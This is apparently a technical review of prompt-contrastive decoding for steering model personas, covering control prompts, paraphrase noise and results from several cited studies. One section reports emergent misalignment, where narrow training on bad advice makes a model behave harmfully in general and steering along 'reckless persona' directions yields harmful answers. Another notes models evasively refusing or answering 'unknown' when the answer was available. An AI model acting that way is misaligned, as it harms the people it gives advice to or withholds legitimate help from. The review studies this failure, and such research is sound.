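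### Tests that separate words from behaviour

A direct test is to score the answers with the trait words masked. The experimenter generates answers with and without the contrast, makes a copy of each with "flattery", "flattering" and similar words blanked out, and has people or a judge model rate how flattering the originals and copies are. If the contrast lowers the scores of the originals but not the masked copies, it has changed little besides the vocabulary. The mask must leave words such as "brilliant" visible, because removing them would also remove the flattery.

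None of these four papers runs this test on a contrast between prompts. Kim and Choi do something similar with their symbol lists. They discard every item containing part of the trait's name, and the remaining items often still reveal the trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal state for a trait matched its own pattern of remaining items best in 57 to 60 of 96 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance. Wang and colleagues take a weaker precaution in their tests on nouns, telling the judge model not to reward an answer merely for mentioning the target word.

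An experimenter can inspect the log-ratios token by token without having the model generate any text. They can write flattering answers that contain no trait words, run the model over them under both prompts and record each token's log-ratio. Log-ratios add up over an answer, so the total for any answer splits exactly into a part from trait words and a part from all other tokens. If the log-ratios in flattering answers without trait words are all near zero, the reference prompt gives the decoder almost no way to distinguish flattery from honesty. The experimenter should count only tokens that pass the plausibility filter, since the others can't affect the output.

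None of the four papers reports such log-ratios for both a prompt that names a trait and one that describes it. Kumar and colleagues count words in the finished text. Their counts show which words disappeared, but not whether the subtraction removed a word directly or the word disappeared because earlier text had changed. For example, once the decoder has replaced "Trump" with "the president", the rest of the sentence changes too.

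Schick and colleagues compared a prompt contrast with a plain word ban, using a general list of offensive words. None of the four papers runs any of the other tests on a prompt contrast. For a persona, the list should contain the trait's name, its inflections and its close synonyms. The experimenter would compare ordinary decoding, the ban and the contrast on the same questions. The contrast would be run twice, once with a reference prompt that names the trait and once with one that describes the conduct in the same sentence pattern and at about the same length. If subtracting the naming prompt reduces flattery no more than the ban does, the second pass through the model has no advantage over banning a short list of words.

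## Reversed, random and meaningless prompts as controls

Almost any text added to a context shifts a model's predictions a little, and contrastive decoding magnifies the shift. So if subtracting a flatterer prompt makes a model less flattering, the prompt's description of flattery may not be the reason. Experimenters can test whether it is by replacing the reference prompt with one that shouldn't work if the description matters, and keeping everything else the same.

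A reversed prompt, such as "You give honest, measured criticism", keeps the original's subject and approximate length but has the opposite meaning. If the result stays the same, it didn't depend on which trait the prompt asked for. Random dictionary words keep real vocabulary but make no request. Random letters of similar length remove the vocabulary too, leaving only the presence of extra tokens. A blank prompt removes those tokens and shows what the decoding rule does by itself.

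The expected effect of a blank reference prompt depends on the target prompt. In self-debiasing, the method of Schick and colleagues that penalises words made likelier by an added warning sentence, the target prompt is the text alone. Deleting the warning makes the two contexts identical, so the method should have no effect. If the target prompt contains a persona or an instruction, contrasting it with a blank still amplifies that persona or instruction. In that case, a blank can work well without casting doubt on the method.

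### Three tests of self-debiasing

Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, applied these controls to self-debiasing with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They defined three pass-or-fail tests:

- **Specification polarity:** They reversed the descriptions of the unwanted text. The method passes if the output becomes more toxic than with no method at all.
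- **Specification importance:** They replaced the descriptions with nonsense or a blank. The method fails if these work about as well as the real descriptions, or better.
- **Domain transferability:** They repeated both tests on ordinary text. The method passes only if it passes them on both kinds of text.

The original prompts were six sentences from Schick and colleagues, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language:". In the reversed version, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" became "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", "a threat" became "help", and "sexually explicit" became "modest". A typical nonsense version was "The following text contains raoh iwie lind alhi okfhhsdf:", and Morabito and colleagues averaged the results of five sets of nonsense prompts. For the blank prompt, they put a single space before the text.

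The model continued 1,200 passages chosen for their high toxicity. The table gives the percentage of continuations with each attribute at the strongest setting (λ = 100), according to Perspective API.

| Added sentence | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 51.9 | 10.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 41.4 | 5.4 | 22.2 |
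| Original | 24.4 | 1.3 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| Reversed | 31.7 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Nonsense | 37.9 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 31.9 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| Single space | 45.2 | 7.4 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 19.0 |

Self-debiasing failed the polarity test because penalising the words that a promise of politeness made more likely also reduced toxicity. It passed the importance test because nonsense and blanks did worse than the real descriptions, but these meaningless prompts still had a considerable effect. The original sentences lowered the average by 12.5 points, the reversed ones by 9.2, nonsense by 6.4 and a single space by 3.2. Only 3.3 of the 12.5 points, about a quarter, depended on describing rudeness rather than politeness.

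As the method's strength, λ, increased, its effect depended less on the prompt's meaning. At λ = 10, the reversed sentences achieved 58% of the original's reduction and nonsense achieved 22%. These shares were 65% and 52% at λ = 50, and 74% and 51% at λ = 100. A single space did not help at λ = 10, where the average rose slightly to 22.7%. Raising the strength until the unwanted behaviour disappears may therefore mean relying more on effects unrelated to what the prompt says.

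The transferability result is less informative. Morabito and colleagues write that self-debiasing passed, but their summary table marks it as failed, and by their own definition it can't pass after failing on polarity. The ordinary passages also produced too little toxic text for a useful comparison. Without self-debiasing, 7 of 1,200 continuations (0.58%) were toxic. The original sentences reduced the count to 1, the reversed ones reduced it to 4, and the nonsense and blank ones each reduced it to 3.

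### How the wrong prompt can lower toxicity

This may be partly because self-debiasing penalises likely words more heavily than unlikely ones. Suppose a swear word is the most likely continuation of a hostile passage, with probability 0.50, and a nonsense sentence happens to raise that to 0.52. At λ = 100, the method multiplies the word's probability by exp(−2), or 0.14. If the nonsense sentence lowers the probability to 0.48 instead, the method leaves the word's original probability unchanged.

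Random disturbances therefore shift probability away from the most likely word, which in these passages is often toxic. The method also uses the largest rise among its six sentences. If each nonsense sentence were independently as likely to raise the swear word's probability as to lower it, at least one would raise it 63 times out of 64. Six identical blanks provide only one chance of a rise, which may partly explain their smaller effect.

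Log-ratios would penalise the same rise far less, by a factor of 0.96 at α = 1. Morabito and colleagues' scores for nonsense are therefore a poor estimate of how a meaningless reference prompt would affect prompt-contrastive decoding.

The reversed sentences lowered toxicity more than nonsense did, so random disturbance can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 may not have treated them as reversed. Morabito and colleagues also tried their own method, which puts an instruction before the text and subtracts nothing. With GPT-2 Large, the average of the six attributes rose from 22.2% to 27.3% with an instruction to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on, and to 32.7% with an instruction to be rude and threatening.

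If a sentence announcing polite language also makes toxic words more likely, penalising those words reduces toxicity. The subtraction then works as designed, but the reversed prompt doesn't have the opposite effect on the model's output. Schick and colleagues predicted something similar for the sentence "The following text is not racist". An experimenter can check for this by running a reversed prompt alone before using it as a control.

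A version of GPT-3, a more capable model, did respond to the direction of the instruction. The polite instruction lowered the average from 11.9% to 7.2%, the rude one raised it to 32.6%, and a nonsense one gave 13.4%. (The paper's text describes the rude instruction's effect as a decrease, but the table shows an increase.) Morabito and colleagues couldn't run self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide its full probabilities, so their results don't show whether a model that follows prompts better would fix the polarity failure.

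Shorter or more repetitive outputs could also explain lower toxicity scores, since text with less content is less likely to include something toxic. Morabito and colleagues don't report the length or fluency of the continuations, although they note that GPT-2 often repeated its input. The scoring service, Perspective API, was also updated during their work. The update lowered the average for the same test at λ = 10 from 28.6% to 16.2%, so toxicity scores from different dates aren't comparable.

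In methods that use a plausibility filter, the filter may also account for a gain, but it doesn't explain every result. In O'Brien and Lewis's reasoning tests, the filter without the contrast gave no significant improvement, while the full method improved results. A method with a nonsense reference still uses the filter, so comparing it with a meaningful reference separates the filter's effect from the effect of the prompt's meaning.

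### Noisy instructions

Deliberately bad prompts can also be the method itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, gave a model a task instruction as the target prompt and a damaged version as the reference prompt. They subtracted 0.3 of the reference logits, which is α = 0.43 in the main formula, and used greedy decoding. They tried four references:

- **Truncated and shuffled:** They removed some of the instruction's words and scrambled the rest.
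- **Null:** They removed the instruction and kept the task's input.
- **Random words:** They replaced the instruction with one random dictionary word.
- **Opposite:** They replaced it with "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right."

The models were not trained on any of the 119 test tasks, which include rewriting questions and correcting grammar. Scores are out of 100 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. Tk-Instruct and OpenSNI are open models trained to follow task instructions.

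| Reference prompt | Tk-Instruct 770M | Tk-Instruct 3B | Tk-Instruct 11B | OpenSNI 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 41.1 | 45.4 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| Truncated and shuffled | 41.7 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Null | 41.8 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Random word | 41.8 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Opposite | 42.2 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 |

The opposite instruction raised the score by 1.3 points on average, and the null instruction raised it by 1.0. The meaning of the opposite instruction therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of its gain. On another set of tasks, the 770M model gained more with the null instruction (1.3 points) than with the opposite one (0.2). Alpaca-7B, which had not been trained on this kind of task, gained about the same amount with each of the three references tested, between 7.3 and 7.8 points.

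Kim and colleagues explain the gains by analogy with anchoring, the human tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. In their account, a noisy instruction anchors the model to a wrong but plausible answer, and subtracting that answer corrects the model's biases. They support this with a strong correlation between how much an instruction hurts performance on its own and how much subtracting it helps. They also report that the model tended to answer "True" in some tasks, and that the contrast made its answers more balanced.

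A simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the contrast amplifies the instruction whenever the reference lacks it, as with any empty reference. A preference for "True" that the model has with or without the instruction keeps its ordinary strength, so the instruction more easily outweighs it. This doesn't require the model to understand the noisy reference, which has no content at all when it is a null instruction.

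One of Kim and colleagues' own controls supports this. When they added the original instruction to the opposite one in the reference prompt, performance did not improve. The original instruction was now in both prompts and largely cancelled, leaving only the order to answer wrongly for the contrast to act on. They give much the same explanation, suggesting that the original instruction anchored the reference predictions. If the meaning of "opposite" had produced the gain, this version should have improved performance too.

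The amount of noise mattered little. Raising the number of random words from 1 to 100 lowered the 3B model's score from 46.5 to 46.1, still above its score of 45.4 without contrast. Changing the share of words removed from the instruction before shuffling had no consistent effect. If the contrast amplifies what the reference lacks, a reference that keeps most of the instruction's words should help less. The lack of a trend suggests these models made little use of the scrambled words.

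With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the 3B model scored 43.2 without contrast and 41.6 with either the null or the random-word reference. This doesn't show that the references themselves were harmful, because the contrast also raised the effective temperature. By the conversion between formulas, subtracting 0.3 of the reference logits without rescaling implies a temperature of 1.43, which multiplied by 0.7 gives 1.0. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the contrast making less likely tokens more probable, which a higher temperature does.

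Amplifying an instruction also makes the model more likely to repeat the instruction's words. In one task, OpenSNI-7B had to fill a blank with a word from a sentence, and the instruction gave "trophy" and "suitcase" as examples. For a sentence whose correct answer was "exercise", the model answered "diet" with ordinary decoding and "trophy" with contrastive decoding. The model's score on this type of task fell from 51.8 to between 42.5 and 43.3, whichever reference Kim and colleagues used. A persona prompt that contains sample phrases could have the same problem.

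### Why better instruction following isn't persona control

Kim and colleagues used tasks with correct answers, and the instruction describes how to reach them. Making the instruction stronger therefore tends to raise the score, even if the reference prompt is meaningless. Their experiments don't measure any character trait, so they can't show that subtracting a description of a trait moves behaviour away from that trait.

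With a persona as the target, subtracting a random-word reference would amplify everything in the persona prompt. That could be useful, but it wouldn't show that subtracting a flatterer has a specific effect on flattery. Showing that would require the flatterer reference to reduce flattery more than the random words do, with α adjusted so that both shift the probabilities by about the same amount overall.

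In safety experiments by Zhong et al. and Zhao et al., random words or an empty reference sometimes did nearly as well as an opposite prompt.

A polarity test for personas also needs a target that differs from both reference prompts. If the target is a blunt critic, replacing the flatterer reference with a blunt critic makes the two prompts nearly identical, and the contrast vanishes. Using the default assistant as the target avoids this. Subtracting a flatterer should then make the answers less flattering, and subtracting a harsh critic should make them more so. If both make the answers less flattering, the effect doesn't depend on whether the reference is flattering or harsh.

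### Reading one fixed answer under two prompts

Comparing finished answers mixes the effect of a prompt with the effect of the words already written. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) separates the two effects by keeping the text fixed. Nadaf was studying why training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general, and wanted to find how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents a reckless speaker before any such training.

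The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt, which asks for a direct, concise answer and describes no speaker. It then reads this answer twice without generating any text, once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives "carefully cautious and helpful guidance". Nadaf averages the model's internal state over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts one average from the other. The procedure covers medicine, finance, sport and code, with 12 questions and 12 pairs of descriptions in each field.

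The answer's tokens are identical in both readings, which Nadaf checks automatically for every pair. Any difference in internal state must therefore come from what the model has read about the speaker. The answer is also neutral, and neither persona wrote it. If the reckless persona had written it, the difference would partly reflect how surprising reckless advice is from a cautious writer.

The system prompts in this design still contain different words, and they can differ in length even though Nadaf matched the descriptions for length. A longer prompt places the answer's tokens later in the context, which could change the internal state regardless of the prompt's meaning. Nadaf records the average difference in length and doesn't claim to have matched the prompts in every respect. Comparing two nonsense prompts with the same difference in length would show how much of the result is explained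 by length.

Nadaf's other controls were pairs of prompts that differed in style, such as formal and casual, or in topic. These show whether the reckless and cautious prompts differ in more than style or topic. The main directions of the persona difference shared 18% of their content with those of the style difference and 10% with those of the topic difference, compared with about 0.2% for random directions. Most of the persona difference was therefore separate from style. An earlier version reused a single formal and casual pair in every field, which made style look more uniform than it was because the control prompts varied less than the persona prompts.

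Even a perfectly controlled difference of this kind describes what the model represents, not what it will do. Nadaf makes the same point and uses separate interventions to test behaviour. Adding the persona directions to the model's internal state produced harmful answers in up to 45.4% of cases. This shows that the directions can affect behaviour. It doesn't show that a persona prompt shifts the internal state far enough along them to do so, or that subtracting token scores would act on them. All the measurements come from one model.

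Contrastive decoding resembles this design in that both contexts contain the same answer, but the contrast determines the words of that answer. In OpenSNI-7B, the original and opposite instructions favoured different tokens at 60% of steps in classification tasks, where answers are short, and at 23% in tasks that require longer text. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing answer that both contexts share, which brings the predictions closer together. Recording the log-ratios while the model reads a fixed neutral answer under both prompts would avoid the influence of words selected by the contrast.

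### Whether models recognise the trait

These controls assume that a model can tell the unwanted trait from harmless text on the same subject. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for social bias using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which only some passages contain enough information to answer. In one example, a woman and a man have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. Without more information, answering "the woman" relies on a stereotype. If the passage adds that the man's child needs extra care, "the man" is the correct answer.

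Yang and colleagues showed models biased and unbiased answers and asked whether they contained bias. For questions about physical appearance, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave "yes" a probability of 99% for biased answers and 97% for correct, unbiased ones. The figures were 90% and 86% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 89% and 79% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models seemed to respond more to the subject than to the bias. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models are oversensitive to certain keywords.

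They also tested whether prompts reduced bias. One method added the words "The answer that does not contain bias" and the type of bias before the model chose. Each cell below shows the figure without this addition on the left and with it on the right.

| Model | Unclear passages: correct (%) | Clear passages: correct (%) | Clear passages: "unknown" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.9 / 57.7 | 44.0 / 33.3 | 31.2 / 42.4 |
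| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9 / 90.0 | 77.3 / 17.1 | 13.4 / 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 / 93.2 | 89.1 / 52.7 | 7.1 / 44.5 |

The prompt appeared to reduce bias because "unknown" is the right answer for the unclear passages. But the models also chose it when the passage contained the answer, and Mistral's accuracy on clear passages fell by 60 points. Mistral's bias score for clear passages still improved from 4.7 to 3.1, because the benchmark leaves "unknown" answers out of that score. In preliminary tests by Morabito and colleagues, ChatGPT showed an extreme form of evasion, persistently refusing to continue the text.

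Yang and colleagues tested ordinary prompts and didn't subtract any predictions. A model may also respond to a description of a trait while writing even if it is bad at judging finished texts. Still, if "biased" mainly makes a model more likely to discuss the subject, subtracting a prompt that contains the word could suppress talk of gender or race without removing the stereotypes.

Evasion is a risk for personas too. Contrasting against a flatterer might make the model avoid all praise, which would look like success if the test used only weak essays. Including excellent essays would reveal the problem, because an honest critic should still praise them.

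## Paraphrasing the persona prompt

Unlike a reversed or random prompt, a paraphrase changes only the wording and keeps the meaning, so ideally it would not change the output. "You are a blunt critic of essays" and "You criticise essays bluntly" describe the same behaviour, but they produce slightly different logits for every token. Contrastive decoding amplifies these differences in wording along with the trait.

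### How wording noise spreads

Suppose that rewording the target prompt shifts a token's logit by e, and rewording the reference prompt shifts the same token's logit by r. By the main formula, the token's score then shifts by

(1 + α)e − αr

Only differences between tokens matter, so e and r are easiest to read as shifts in the gap between two competing tokens, such as "weak" and "great". Over many possible wordings, they behave like random errors. The table assumes that e and r have the same variance. It gives the variance of the final gap as a multiple of the variance that rewording the target causes in ordinary decoding.

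| What changes | Formula | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts, with identical shifts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the reference prompt | α² | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the target prompt | (1 + α)² | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| Both prompts, with independent shifts | (1 + α)² + α² | 2.5 | 5 | 13 |

With independent shifts, the variance grows 5 times at α = 1 and 13 times at α = 2, so the typical error becomes 2.2 and 3.6 times as large. With identical shifts it doesn't grow at all, because (1 + α)e − αe is just e. Real prompts probably fall somewhere between. If the two shifts have a correlation of ρ, the multiple is

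1 + 2α(1 + α)(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.8, this gives 1.8 at α = 1 and 3.4 at α = 2.

Experimenters should therefore write both prompts from one template. If the target is "You review essays, and your comments are blunt", the reference could be "You review essays, and your comments are flattering". If they later change the target to "As a reviewer of essays, you make blunt comments", they should change the reference in the same way. Rewording both prompts causes less variation than rewording the target alone when ρ is above α/(2(1 + α)), which is 0.25 at α = 1 and 0.33 at α = 2.

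This affects the choice of reference. An opposite persona can share every word with the target except the trait. An empty context shares nothing, so the target's wording noise is multiplied by 4 at α = 1 and by 9 at α = 2. The usual default assistant prompt shares at most an opening such as "You are a". If the reference stays fixed while the target wording varies, the reference's phrasing adds the same unknown error to every run, so the test can't detect it.

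The derivation assumes that changing the template shifts the logits by about the same amount regardless of which trait fills the slot. This assumption is plausible for a change in punctuation, but less plausible for a change that suits one trait better than the other.

### Five wordings of the same constraints

Dong and colleagues ran the only direct test of this kind among the studies covered here. They worded the system prompts for IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, in five ways and contrasted each with the same default assistant prompt. They don't name the model, but the scores for one wording match their main results for Qwen-2.5-7B exactly. The names of the wordings come from the paper's table, and the numbers are percentages of instructions followed. Loose accuracy is the more forgiving of the two measures.

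| Wording | Strict, no contrast | Strict, α = 1 | Loose, no contrast | Loose, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | 63.8 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| Sentences | 56.8 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| Concise | 57.6 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| Structured | 62.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 70.6 |
| Emphasis | 62.6 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 71.7 |

Without contrast, strict accuracy varies by 7.0 points across wordings. At α = 1 it varies by 3.6 points, about half as much. The spread in loose accuracy falls by only about a third, from 6.0 points to 4.1. Accuracy improves with every wording, which supports Dong and colleagues' claim that their gains don't depend on one lucky phrasing.

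The size of the gain depends on the phrasing. In Dong and colleagues' table, the gains in strict accuracy range from 1.2 to more than 11 points, although they describe the gains as consistent, at 5.4 to 7.2 points. The average they report, 6.1 points, is about right. The scores fit a total of 834 instructions, so with the contrast the model followed 10 more instructions under the listing wording and nearly 100 more under the sentences wording. Rewording one model's prompt changed the gain more than switching models did, since the gains of the five models in the main IFEval results ranged from 1.1 to 8.5 points.

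Adding the contrast also swapped the best and worst wordings. Picking the best ordinary prompt and then turning on the contrast, the two-stage procedure that Dong and colleagues recommend, would have given 65.0% here, while trying all five wordings with the contrast on would have given 68.6%. The latter is 4.8 points above the best ordinary prompt. The sentences wording seems to gain 11 points, but much of that only makes up for its low score without contrast.

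Dong and colleagues' main results for Qwen-2.5-7B used the wording that produced the smallest gain, so they may understate how much the method can improve that model. The results also don't show how much the other four models would have gained with different wording.

It isn't clear which style of prompt gained so much. The table labels version 0 "listing" and version 1 "sentences", but in the appendix version 0 is two plain sentences and version 1 is a numbered list. The appendix may have the two versions swapped, because the example prompt for the main experiment is a numbered list and that experiment's scores match the "listing" row.

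If the appendix were right, the results would fit the advice about templates fairly well. Versions 1 to 3 open with "You are a helpful assistant", nearly the same words as the reference prompt, and would have gained about 12, 8 and 4 points. Versions 0 and 4 open differently and would have gained 1 and 5. But five prompts with doubtful labels can't establish this pattern, and the two wordings with the lowest starting scores also had the most room to improve.

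The five versions are also not all strict paraphrases. The original prompt asked the model to "highlight at least 3 sections" and gave an example with the highlighted text between asterisks. Versions 3 and 4 ask for markdown section titles instead of highlighting. A model that wrote ordinary headings would follow those prompts, but a program that checks for highlighted text might mark it wrong. Some of the spread without contrast may come from small changes in meaning like this one.

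### Why scores can vary less when logits vary more

The derivation implies that, with a fixed reference and α = 1, the wording noise in the gap between two tokens should double. The scores nevertheless became more alike. These results are compatible because a checker records whether a constraint was met rather than the logits, and noise changes that outcome only when the competing tokens' logits are close.

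For example, any clear wording of "do not use any commas" makes a comma less likely than it is under the default prompt, so the comma's log-ratio is strongly negative in every version. In ordinary decoding, some wordings lower the comma's probability just enough for another token to be chosen, and others lower it not quite enough. Contrastive decoding puts the comma's score far below those of competing tokens under every wording, although the size of the gap may vary more between wordings than it does in ordinary decoding.

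In an invented example, "weak" is on average 0.5 logits behind "great" under a blunt-critic prompt and 3 behind under the reference. The contrast adds 2.5α to the gap, so "weak" leads by 2.0 at α = 1 and by 4.5 at α = 2. For a second pair of words, unrelated to bluntness, "essay" leads "draft" by 0.5 on average under both prompts. Rewording shifts each gap at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 under each prompt. The table shows how often greedy decoding would choose "weak" over "great", and how often it would switch from "essay" to "draft".

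| Outcome over many wordings | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" wins, independent shifts | 16% | 96% | 99% |
| "Draft" wins, independent shifts | 16% | 33% | 39% |
| "Weak" wins, identical shifts | 16% | over 99% | over 99% |
| "Draft" wins, identical shifts | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Contrastive decoding makes the choice that expresses the persona more reliable, even though its logits become noisier, because the average gap grows faster than the noise. The neutral choice becomes less reliable because both prompts produce similar predictions for it, so the contrast adds only noise. Writing the prompts from one template prevents this loss of reliability.

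Contrast could therefore make a trait more stable under paraphrase but the rest of the answer less stable. IFEval measures only whether an answer meets the constraints in the prompt, so its scores would reflect the improvement but not most of the damage. The reverse would be true of scores on a mathematical problem where the persona and reference prompts lead to the same sum, because they would reflect damage to the answer but not the more stable trait. Nobody seems to have tested whether the strong student's decline in Dong and colleagues' experiments depends on the wording of the prompts.

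### Short and detailed personas

Readability is scored as a school grade on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, with no pass mark, so it shows more directly how much a change of wording affects the text. In the experiment with writers of different ages, Dong and colleagues used two prompts for each age, one labelled "detailed". They print only one prompt per age, so we don't know what the extra detail was.

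For a six-year-old, whose intended grade is 2, Llama-3.1-8B without contrast wrote at grade 5.6 with the short prompt and 3.9 with the detailed one. At α = 2, it wrote at grades 4.9 and 4.1. Contrast brought the short prompt closer to the target but did not help with the detailed prompt, perhaps because the model was already writing about as simply as it would in an essay. For this model, adding detail worked better than adding contrast. In the other four models, the short prompt at α = 2 produced simpler text than the detailed prompt alone. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, wrote at grade 5.7 with the short prompt and contrast, and 6.7 with only the detailed prompt. Using detail and contrast together gave the simplest text in those four models.

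The results for an eighteen-year-old, whose intended grade is 12, are less encouraging. Each cell gives the grade at α = 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Wording that gave harder essays | Wording that gave easier essays |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.2 / 13.8 / 12.9 | 12.1 / 8.7 / 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 15.9 / 14.1 / 12.2 | 14.4 / 9.9 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 15.8 / 13.9 / 12.0 | 12.2 / 9.0 / 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 / 13.2 / 12.5 | 11.3 / 9.6 / 9.3 |
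| Olmo-3.1-32B | 14.5 / 14.3 / 13.6 | 12.0 / 10.4 / 10.4 |

The easier essays appear to have come from the detailed wording, though the labels are not entirely clear. With that wording, Qwen-2.5-7B's essays were already at the target level without contrast, and α = 2 lowered them to 3.6 grades below it. With the other wording, the essays were about three grades too hard without contrast, and α = 2 brought them within one grade of the target, and within half a grade for three of the five models.

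The default reference's effect on this persona seems to depend on how the persona prompt is worded. The Qwen-2.5-14B essays that were about three grades too easy came from one of two prompts, and the other prompt produced essays almost exactly at grade 12. An α tuned for one description of a persona may be badly wrong for another of the same persona.

The contrast didn't consistently increase or decrease the difference between the two wordings' results. These are the average differences over the five models, in grades.

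| Persona | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-old | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Twelve-year-old | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Eighteen-year-old | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

If reading level scaled like a logit and the reference stayed fixed, each difference between wordings would double at α = 1 and triple at α = 2. Only the difference for the eighteen-year-old comes close to doubling at α = 1, and it narrows again at α = 2. Text can become only so simple, which may explain why the wordings for the younger personas end up close together. The two twelve-year-old prompts also differ in more than detail, because one describes a child and the other a middle-school student, with intended grades of 6 and 7. In all five models, results from the two eighteen-year-old prompts differed more at α = 1 than without contrast, so the halving of the spread on IFEval is not a general property of the method.

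Dong and colleagues also vary how much the prompt says about a persona. The test, Prompt-Steering, measures how far persona statements in the system prompt can move a model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one statement, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 without contrast and 0.73 at α = 2. With five statements and no contrast, it scored 0.85. The main results show the same order in all five models, although the last two scores are close for Olmo-3.1-32B, at 0.91 and 0.93. By these figures, contrast closes only part of the gap between one statement and five, although Dong and colleagues write that it lets one statement achieve what would otherwise take several. Five statements with α = 2 scored highest, at 0.91 to 0.97. The scores call for some caution because a more detailed table in the same paper gives Llama 1.01 for one statement at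 α = 2, which is above the scale's maximum.

The tests of age personas and persona statements can't show how much of the difference comes from phrasing alone, because the more detailed prompts also give the model more information. The fuller descriptions of toxic text in self-debiasing did the same.

### Synonyms and formatting

In 2021, Schick and colleagues tested several kinds of rewording separately. They tested them on self-diagnosis, in which a model reads a finished text and judges whether it contains something undesirable, rather than on their related decoding method. The template put the text in quotation marks and continued "Question: Does the above text contain a threat? Answer:". They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and checked the verdicts against an automatic rating service on 20,000 texts for each of six attributes. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, from 117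 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two of T5, with 2.8 and 11 billion.

Replacing words in the template or using "True" and "False" as the answers made little difference. Removing the quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it severely in almost all the models.

The wording of the attribute description affected the small models most. When the question used the term "toxic language" without explaining it, they did no better than chance, while the larger models still did reasonably well. Describing the attribute as "offensive, abusive or hateful language" improved the small models' judgements over the default description, but it made no real difference to the largest GPT-2 and worsened the results of both T5 models.

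These results don't carry over directly to decoding. Schick and colleagues used 2,000 separate texts to choose a cut-off for turning probabilities into verdicts. If they chose a new cut-off for each template, a wording that raised the probability of "Yes" equally for every text would not have changed accuracy. A decoder has no such correction, so a wording that makes one token more likely at every step changes the output throughout.

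*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) provides some support for the importance of labels. It measured how strongly the answer's logit responds to each input token. In GPT-JT-6B, with a prompt that labelled its parts "SENTENCE", "QUESTION" and "ANSWER", the average token of the instruction and labels had about three to five times as much influence as the average token of the sentence to be judged. This suggests that rewording the instructions can matter more than an equally small change to the user's text. The figures come from classification tasks on an older 6-billion-parameter model, and don't show how instructions affect a long answer.

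A paraphrase test for personas should therefore vary the layout as well as the words. Lists, headings, capital letters and line breaks are also the easiest features to copy into the reference prompt, which may cancel their effects. Dong and colleagues' five IFEval wordings differ mostly in layout, but their reference prompt was always a single sentence, so the effects of that formatting could not cancel.

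### Averaging over several wordings

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that paraphrased the reference prompt while keeping the target fixed, and none that averaged the token scores of a prompt contrast over several wordings. The closest to a paraphrase test is in ROSE, which compared two differently worded reverse prompts and found nearly the same gains on CValues. Nadaf came closest to averaging over wordings by using many pairs of persona descriptions, but averaged internal states instead of token scores.

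The formula for wording noise does predict what averaging would achieve. Suppose the decoder runs m wordings of the target prompt and k wordings of the reference, and uses the mean logit of each group. With independent shifts of equal variance, the noise in the final gap is

(1 + α)²/m + α²/k

times that of a single prompt in ordinary decoding. The target's wording deserves more of the computation because its noise has the larger multiplier. The best division is in the ratio of 1 + α to α, or two target wordings for every reference wording at α = 1. Six passes, divided four and two, reduce the multiple from 5 to 1.5. Reaching 1, the level of ordinary decoding with a single prompt, takes nine passes at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2. One pair of prompts with perfectly matched wording noise would reach it with two passes, so sharing a template is far cheaper where it works.

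Averaging also can't remove what all the wordings share. If every version of the reference contains "flattery", the mean still suppresses that word. To avoid this lexical leakage, some of the paraphrases would have to describe the conduct without naming it. Averaging logits also amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, so a token loses much of its score if a single target wording makes it extremely unlikely, even if the other wordings favour it.

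Lu and colleagues generated slightly altered versions of each input and left the instructions unchanged. They measured sensitivity as the share of predictions that differed from the most common one. Across models and prompts, sensitivity correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.88 under sampling and −0.55 under greedy decoding). They then modified the decoder to lower an answer's score if its logit varied a lot between the altered inputs.

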